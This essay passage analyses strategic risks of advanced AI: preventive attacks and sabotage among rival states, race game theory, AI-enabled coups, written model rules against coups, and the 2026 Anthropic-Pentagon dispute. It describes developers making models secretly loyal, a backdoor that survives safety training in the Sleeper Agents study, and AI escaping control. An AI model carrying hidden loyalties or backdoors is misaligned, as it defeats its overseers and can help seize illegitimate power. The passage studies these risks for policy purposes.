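P(advantage) is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. P(hostile intent) is its estimate of the chance that the leader would then use it to dominate. The table gives the expected loss from waiting.

| | Hostile intent 0.1 | Hostile intent 0.4 | Hostile intent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
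| Advantage 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 40 (attack) |
| Advantage 0.9 | 9 | 36 (attack) | 72 (attack) |

Because the two probabilities multiply, a low value of either one is enough to prevent an attack. If either the chance of an advantage or the chance of hostile intent is below 0.3, the rival won't attack the leader, even if the other chance is 1.

Reassurance also matters more as the advantage becomes more likely. Reducing the perceived chance of hostile intent from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the expected loss by 8 when the chance of an advantage is 0.2, and by 36 when it is 0.9. If a government waits until its AI is clearly ahead to reassure its rivals, their suspicion will already be at its most dangerous.

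The attack may also fail. If it has only an even chance of removing the danger, the rival's expected loss must be above 60 before it strikes, which is true only in the bottom right cell of the table. Leaders can therefore discourage an attack by protecting their data centers as well as by appearing peaceful. But the rival may take this protection as a sign that they are preparing a bid for dominance.

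### Can a leader prove that it will hold back?

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to convincing rivals that the United States would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival.

The power shift problem is that a country's conduct today, while others can still punish it, is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't. Penalties that seem severe now may also become trivial. If AI makes a country enormously richer, losing a trillion dollars may no longer deter it.

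The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Voters may replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A rival only has to suspect that this will happen, whether or not power really changes people. If the rival is certain that the leading state will gain the advantage, the figures above imply that it attacks when it puts the chance of such a change above 30/100, or 0.3, even if it fully trusts the present government.

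A restrained government might try to prove itself by accepting a loss that an aggressive one would refuse. Patell and Guest show that this doesn't work if the government takes the loss up front, regardless of what it does later. Suppose a government would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive one would gain 50 from dominating its rival. A restrained government gains nothing from dominating, so it will give up at most 30 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive government will give up as much as 80, because avoiding the attack saves it 30 and lets it gain the 50 later. The aggressive government will therefore accept any loss that the restrained one would. The same is true of later costs that can't be avoided, such as maintaining a foreign base.

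A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word is more promising. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating its rival, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. Changes of government also matter less, unless a new government wants dominance so much that the penalty doesn't deter it.

A penalty can also reveal the leader's type in one special case, where an aggressive leader is so afraid of losing its advantage that it would rather fight at once than leave the advantage unused. If the penalty is at least 80, this leader would also rather fight at once than use the advantage later and accept the penalty. It will therefore refuse to make the promise, while a restrained leader will make it.

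The difficulty is finding a penalty that is large enough and that somebody can still impose. The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to an adversary and won, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since many leaders would rather preside over a prosperous and admired country than rule the world as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

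They therefore consider material penalties. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States attacked. Money is a poor choice, because the United States must get it back eventually and could attack the next day. AI chips might work better. The United States could house many of them abroad and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise not to attack. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. An American government with a decisive advantage might try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

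Another approach is to make it impossible for the United States to dominate its rivals, through steps that Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees." Developers could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for conquest or refuses to use them for that purpose. Engineers could also design weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that shut down when they enter another country's airspace. If such guarantees worked and rivals could check them, American motives would no longer matter.

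Neither condition is close to being met. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would need proof both that the systems they know about are safe and that no secret ones exist. An AI that refuses to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people then turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack can still be used for aggression if its owner can make it falsely detect one.

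For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one. The wording of such a law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a quick strike by machines could have fallen outside it.

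Some of these signals could backfire. New rules for AI-designed superweapons may lead a rival to think that the government expects to have some. If the rules lower the rival's estimate of the chance of hostile intent from 0.5 to 0.4 but raise its estimate of the chance of an advantage from 0.5 to 0.8, its expected loss rises from 25 to 32, and it attacks.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the case they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain the advantage. If a rival thinks the chance is even, the United States in their example only has to bring the perceived chance of hostile intent below 0.6, rather than prove that it is harmless. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs reassurance only until then.

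### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume much less trust between states. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state would begin by spying. It could then escalate to having insiders corrupt the training data, hacking the cooling systems of data centers, and finally bombing the data centers or threatening other targets. Burying the data centers would be a poor defense, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and give rivals years to interfere.

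If they are right, the leading government's motives matter less, because rivals would wreck its project whether it was ambitious or frightened. But the theory still depends on rivals being suspicious of those motives. If states compete only for safety, as Hendrycks and his co-authors write, an American monopoly would be dangerous to China only because China could not be sure of American intentions, or because the Americans might lose control of their AI.

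The risk that a leader will lose control of its AI weakens the case for reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and a 40 percent chance that it would then be hostile. If domination by a hostile leader counts as a loss of 100, the rival's expected loss is 20. If the rival also sees a 15 percent chance that the leader's AI will escape control and do equal damage, its expected loss rises to 35, which is enough to make it attack. Even a leader with a perfect record of restraint can't remove that added fear without showing that its AI is safe.

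In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney estimates probabilities for MAIM in the case where the United States leads. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

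One analyst thinks China will find it hard to trust American promises, because the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that stood in its way and could do so more easily with a decisive advantage. But he also points out that even if the United States were sure to defeat China, it might not think the victory worth the lost trade and the risk to American cities.

China also has reasons not to attack. It may fear retaliation, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough to stay safe. It may never find the right moment, because data centers and training runs grow gradually and no single step is clearly intolerable. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, and this probably makes it more careful.

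RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, however, rates the absolute probability of war as low. This does not flatly contradict Delaney, because most of the sabotage he has in mind would fall short of war. His first two figures imply a 42 percent chance of attacks serious enough to cause a six-month delay, but cyberattacks alone might cause that delay.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives a reason to expect little preventive war. A state with well-protected nuclear weapons can still destroy cities after losing every battle, so a contest between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is weaker, and a government defending its own survival will usually accept more risk than one that merely wants to dominate. Commitment problems lead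 to war only when a large shift in power is coming, and Fearon doubts that AGI can cause a large enough shift between nuclear powers.

Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a rival might attack to stop a superweapon that could never have worked. But he also thinks China might welcome American progress. If China expects to copy the technology and put it to better use, it has good reason to spy on American laboratories but no reason to bomb them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also predicts that preventive war is unlikely if policymakers share the doubts it raises about AGI's value in battle. These reassuring estimates therefore depend on leaders being about as skeptical as the analysts.

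States also have ways to manage the danger other than threatening sabotage. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whoever is ahead.

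### Could self-interest stop the race?

If each state fears the other's victory, both may feel forced to race even though both would prefer to stop. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) analyzes the AI race in these terms. According to a RAND newsletter, Washington and Beijing could escape the dilemma if they decided that the risks of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first.

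Katzke and Futerman think this is already the right conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap* they describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Suppose each gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that stops alone gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't match this description.) A state should then stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is more than one in nine. But if each state wanted to win so much that racing alone was worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each would do better to race even if it were sure the other would stop.

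Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control must be before self-interest favors a moratorium. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both. If it paused to make its AI safe, there is no such risk, but a pausing state is likely to lose to one that races. A safe victory is worth 1, and the cost of losing control, C, is measured against it. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

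C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. The thresholds for two equally capable states are as follows.

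| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state should do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

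In an unequal race, by contrast, a state with an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The weaker state should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader pauses, because recklessness is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader would pause while the weaker state raced, and an agreement would mainly have to restrain the weaker state.

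In this simple model, each state makes a single choice, and the race ends when one of them wins. Even if both states pause, one eventually wins safely. A permanent ban, by contrast, would give neither state that prize and might be harder to accept. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a compatible result with a different series of games, in which adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible.

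Roussel and colleagues believe a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments have become more worried about AI since 2023. But C is the ratio of how bad a state thinks a loss of control would be to how good it thinks victory would be, so C also depends on how much the state wants to win. Suppose two equally capable governments fear a loss of control equally, but the second values victory three times as highly as the first. If C is 4 for the first, it is about 1.3 for the second. When uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, the first will pause if its rival does, but the second will race even against a rival that has stopped.

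## How many people must share the motive

A leader's ambition has little effect unless other people carry out the leader's orders. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that even a tyrant who drove his subjects like animals had to win over his own guards. Soldiers must fight, officials must pass on instructions and collect taxes, and workers must keep the trains and power stations running. They don't have to share the leader's motive, and many obey for pay, from habit or out of fear, but any of them can refuse.

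In March 1920, troops hostile to the new German republic occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. The elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but too few officials and workers cooperated for him to govern, and he gave up after four days.

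Suppose a seizure of power needs 20 people in key posts, any of whom can stop it by refusing. If each independently complies with probability 0.7, the chance that all comply is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the plan needs only three people, the chance is 0.7³, or 0.34, which is about 430 times higher, although nobody has become more ambitious or more obedient. For 20 people to give the leader the same chance as three, each would have to comply with probability 0.95.

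### People follow the likely winner

In real coups people watch one another, so their choices are not independent. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people involved in Ghana's coups, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, and if the army splits, civil war may follow. So he cares more about which side other officers will back than about which side he prefers. This is why plotters hurry to seize the broadcasting station and announce that they have already won.

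Private opinion can have little effect on whether an officer joins a coup. Suppose he loses 50 if he backs the losing side. If he backs the winner, he gains 10 if he prefers that side and nothing if he doesn't. An officer who likes the coup should join if its chance of success is above about 45 percent, and one who dislikes it should join above about 55 percent. Their opinions make a difference only if the chance is between those two figures.

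Suppose the coup looks strong half the time, and each of the 20 people complies with probability 0.98. The other half of the time it looks weak, and each complies with probability 0.42. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that all 20 comply is now about 0.33, almost the same as for three people who decide independently. Needing cooperators therefore restrains a leader less than the figure of 0.0008 suggests. An ambitious leader can succeed with very few people who share the motive if many others expect the leader to win.

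By the same logic, a coup can fail quickly. In August 1991, Soviet officials who between them controlled the army, the police and the KGB tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, climbed onto a tank to denounce them, and state television showed it. Army units hesitated, some changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. According to Singh, the plotters failed because they never convinced the armed forces that they were certain to win.

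### If AI replaces the followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make human cooperators unnecessary. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system. If these systems staffed the army, the ministries and the factories, and all obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent, and a strike like the one that defeated Kapp would fail. One person's motive might therefore be enough.

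They describe several routes to this position. A head of state might insist on military AI that puts the leader's orders first. An AI's developers might make it secretly loyal to themselves. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for their own use and gain a large advantage in planning and weapons design. Forethought thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

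A coup might not require AI to replace everyone. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. If Singh is right, this works because most of those other forces wait to see who is winning. Machines that made the likely winner clear early could bring the remaining humans into line, much as plotters once did by capturing a broadcasting station.

A coup in one country could also lead to domination of the world if rapid progress in AI has given that country extreme superiority over all others. The need for many people's cooperation would then no longer restrain the new ruler, either at home or abroad. A president who controls weapons directly could disarm a foreign rival without relying on officers who may think the order criminal.

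Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could later replace even the closest supporters with loyal AI. Supporters who foresee this should refuse to help, for the same reason that Bostrom's conspirators fear one another. But their refusal would only matter if they foresaw the danger while the leader still needed them.

### Opportunity can awaken ambition

Leaders who ask for obedient AI may have no plan to seize power. A president may want policies carried out faster, and an executive may want engineers who don't argue. Forethought observes that loyal AI serves leaders' immediate interests "quite apart from any intentions they might have to seize power" later. A leader could therefore acquire the means for a coup without ever having considered one.

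Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only once they have a clear opportunity. This fits the earlier threshold calculation, in which a cautious actor whose preferences stay the same holds back when the odds are poor and makes the attempt when they are good. A leader who depends on 20 people may therefore show only restraint until AI replaces them.

Motive therefore depends partly on capability. A leader may be much more willing to use an option once it exists than earlier measurements suggested. This makes motive and capability harder to separate as causes, because a change in technology can change both the chance that the option exists and the chance that a leader tries to use it.

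Removing the opportunity for a coup also does more than make one harder, because it may keep some leaders from ever wanting one. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such protections on the way to seizing power. The protections are therefore likely to work better against a leader tempted by a sudden opportunity than against one who has wanted absolute power all along, for whom motive remains decisive.

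Forethought hopes that leaders will agree to these protections now, while none of them knows who would benefit from a coup and who would be harmed. This reasoning appeals most to people who think they may lose, so a president or executive who already expects to control the best AI has less reason to agree.

### Would power stay distributed?

There are several reasons to doubt that one person could ever dominate without other people's help. Armies and ministries will not replace their staff with AI overnight, and the AI may not be loyal to one person. Forethought itself does not expect AI to obey institutional leaders slavishly by default. Lawmakers, journalists and officers will press for systems that follow the law, especially in the armed forces. If many companies, courts, parties and ordinary citizens also have capable AI, power may stay spread out without any special effort.

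But a default can fail under pressure, which weakens this reply. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The soldiers might then obey an illegal order because of an omission that seemed minor in the rush.

Rivals can also check one another. A company that prepared a coup would have to fear the government and other companies, and a president would have to fear the legislature, the courts and the states that command their own police. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher if only one project builds the most advanced AI, but still serious if there are several. A rival can stop an attempt only if it notices in time and is strong enough. A very large lead in AI would weaken rivals as well as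 soldiers and officials, so this check is least reliable when one actor has a decisive strategic advantage.

The remaining possibility is to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. If they did so reliably, a leader who replaced human soldiers with AI would still face refusal. AI systems might even refuse more firmly than people. An officer who dislikes a coup may join it because he expects it to succeed, but an AI need not fear prison or care which side wins.

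Copies of one AI model, however, are likely to respond to the same order in the same way. If one model fills all 20 key posts and complies with probability 0.7, the chance that all 20 comply is about 0.7, not 0.0008. If three companies each supply a model and the plan needs all three to comply, the chance falls to 0.34, provided the models behave independently. They may not if the companies use similar training data and methods. So a government that wants AI to act as a check needs different models in posts that depend on one another, as well as good rules for each model.

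### Written rules for AI systems

In 2025, Forethought advised AI developers to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that describe how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Claude must refuse whatever the instructions or arguments, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning is the same as Forethought's. People who seized power in the past needed many people's help, and AI could make that help unnecessary, so Claude should refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

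In less severe cases than this absolute prohibition covers, the constitution asks Claude to use judgment. People often seek power legitimately, by winning elections or making better products. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a process most people would call fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These tests are sensible, but a coup leader will usually claim to be protecting the country's constitution from someone else, and an AI may see only a small part of what is happening.

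OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, is broader. The versions from late 2025 commit the company, in all its deployments, to keeping its models out of persecution and mass surveillance. They also rule out uses that undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation. Using the models to rig an election or crush the opposition would break these principles. The two companies' documents differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic's treats the loss of human cooperators as a danger in its own right and gives the model the job of replacing them as a check.

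A written rule works only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own rules, using AI to write the test questions and judge the answers. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. The statements covered all kinds of behavior, so the result doesn't show how often a model would refuse to help with a coup. More worryingly, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained a hidden behavior into a model in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and standard safety training failed to remove it. A model that passes ordinary tests may therefore still serve someone's secret purpose.

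The rules also constrain the model more than they constrain the company. Developers can revise the text or train another model on different principles, and Anthropic says in its constitution that some of its specialized models do not fully fit it. A government might ask for such a model, and might have good reasons, since an army cannot rely on a weapon that may reject its orders as illegitimate in the middle of a battle.

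### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government shut an AI company out of defense work after the company refused to allow two uses the government wanted. Neither use was a coup, but one of them, lethal autonomous warfare, would have machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order. The dispute also shows that a supplier can lose defense work if it refuses.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. The military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to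 drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company believed that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that giving in would betray the purpose its founders created it for. Improvements in the technology could remove the concern about reliability, but not the objection based on the company's purpose.

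In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (now titled secretary of war), ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

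Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day, according to Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

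### The government's case

Liang reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The charge rests on a serious principle, that the elected president and Congress, rather than an unelected AI executive, should decide how the country uses force. That principle should also matter to anyone worried about coups, because an executive who could decide which orders an army's AI will obey would hold a dangerous amount of power. Forethought counts such executives among the people most likely to stage a coup.

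The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and underlying parameters. He also doubted that the company would keep its software running, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail.

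The strength of this argument depends on what Anthropic could do. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it, could not see directly how the military used it, and could not enforce the restrictions by technical means. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that states its limits openly and helps a dissatisfied customer leave has much less power than one with a hidden off switch.

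But the company would still train the next version. The appeals court in Washington pointed out that the military can't keep using an old model forever, so it depends on Anthropic's future choices as well as its past ones. The military depends in the same way on every supplier of advanced AI, including those that accept every lawful use.

The "all lawful uses" clause would not itself authorize a coup, because a coup is illegal, but someone has to decide whether an order is lawful when it arrives. A human soldier can refuse a plainly criminal order. If an AI assumes that its commander's orders are lawful, nobody applies the legal limit until a court hears the case, and after a successful coup there may be no independent court. Even if a government is right that elected officials should set the limits, it may still need an AI that refuses when those officials break the law.

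### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | Blocked the government's measures, March 26 | Left the designation in force, April 8 |
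| Main decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March decision was still open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She thought officials' behavior showed that they did not believe Anthropic would sabotage Claude. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. Afterwards, his department kept negotiating and wrote that the two sides were "very close." Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she rejected the wider punishment, which extended to business unrelated to the military.

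In April the appeals court left the designation in place, MeriTalk reported, because it gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict than to the money one company might lose. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI safety. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority thought this applied even if the company meant well. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. The two courts can therefore both be right about what counts as a supply chain risk, but they disagree about why the government acted.

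Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, which does not include a contractor openly enforcing limits on the use of its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

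The designation under the 2018 law was still in force in November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take up the case because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

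### When a supplier can be replaced

By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The refusal made the government change suppliers, but there is little sign that it stopped the government from getting AI for the uses it wanted.

A supplier's refusal differs from that of the officials who defied Kapp because another supplier may be able to replace it. If a plan needs three people, and each independently complies with probability 0.7, all three will comply with probability 0.34. If the plan needs only one of three suppliers, each equally likely to comply, at least one will do so with probability 0.97. Having several AI companies therefore protects against a coup only if the government has to use several of them at once. If it can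 pick whichever company is most willing, having more companies makes it easier to find one that will comply.

The penalty may also influence the other companies. Defense News reports that Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Companies that expect their competitors to give in have less reason to hold out, much as officers have less reason to resist a coup they expect to succeed. This effect does not depend on whether the government meant to make an example of anyone. But refusing can also bring rewards. Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision.

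Congress could reduce the penalty for refusing without giving companies a veto. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), the next year's defense appropriation bill contained language in July 2026 that would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it had declined contract terms. Under such a rule, the Pentagon could still buy from another company, but the company that refused would lose only the contract.

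## Historical cases: the American atomic monopoly and two contrasts

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union, its one serious rival, and people who doubt that a leader in AI would try to rule the world often cite this restraint. But this was restraint only to the extent that the United States could have succeeded, and it is unclear how much the bombs would have let it take.

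### How large was the advantage?

The Department of Energy (1993) has declassified the number of bombs in the stockpile for each year. Older estimates in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* are higher but show the same slow early growth.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

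At first most of these bombs were stored as unassembled parts. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in August 1946 Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that the country's most significant atomic weakness was that no organization could assemble a bomb at short notice. Early in 1948 a team of 39 people still needed two days to assemble one. The only trained team was in the Pacific preparing for tests, and it was doubtful whether the country could assemble 20 bombs in a month.

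Few American aircraft could carry atomic bombs. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) found that well into 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 suitable bombers, all at one base in New Mexico. It had more than 120 by January 1949. By June 1950 it had more than 260 (*Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, Dingman 1988, using Rosenberg's figures), but by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The United States therefore had few bombs during its monopoly, which ended just as the arsenal was becoming large.

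This weakness was partly a choice. After Hiroshima, President Harry Truman held back production in case the United Nations banned the bomb. Other causes were less deliberate. The Army handed the program to a new civilian commission in some confusion, and engineers saw little point in stockpiling a design they knew to be obsolete. The numbers were so secret that James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, didn't know them. But a government that wanted to rule the world would surely have made bombs as fast as it could from the start, and once the United States did hurry, its stockpile grew thirteenfold in two years. The small arsenal of 1947 was thus partly a result of modest aims, so it isn't a wholly separate explanation of American restraint.

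### What would an atomic offensive have achieved?

In October 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what their planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of six officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The report examined a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would strike 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The plan required 133 bombs.

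The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Aviation fuel would soon run short. But the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or critically weaken its hold on the people. Most Soviet citizens would probably resent the Americans and fight harder. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken only later, as their fuel and equipment ran out.

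Even this was optimistic, because the committee had instructions to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The Joint Chiefs ordered a separate study of whether the bombers would get through. They also cautioned that the forecast of Soviet morale was an informed opinion on a question nobody could settle. The committee still considered the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and it called the advantages of using it early in a war "transcending".

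Western Europe was in effect a hostage, because Soviet forces would probably take Paris in a war, whatever happened to Moscow. An American plan from 1946 listed 113 Soviet divisions and another 84 from countries under Soviet control, against 17 on the Allied side.

Readers of Katja Grace's guide to *Superintelligence* argued over whether the United States could have won anyway. One thought it could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and kept replacing its bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few more cities would not have crippled it. The stockpile figures support this reply for 1946 and 1947. They are less conclusive for 1949, because the United States could have gone on making bombs for years while Soviet aircraft had almost no way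 to reach American factories. American planners expected to win such a war, but only after three years or more. Whether the advantage was decisive therefore depended partly on whether the government would accept a third world war and the loss of most of Europe during it.

### Who wanted to use the monopoly?

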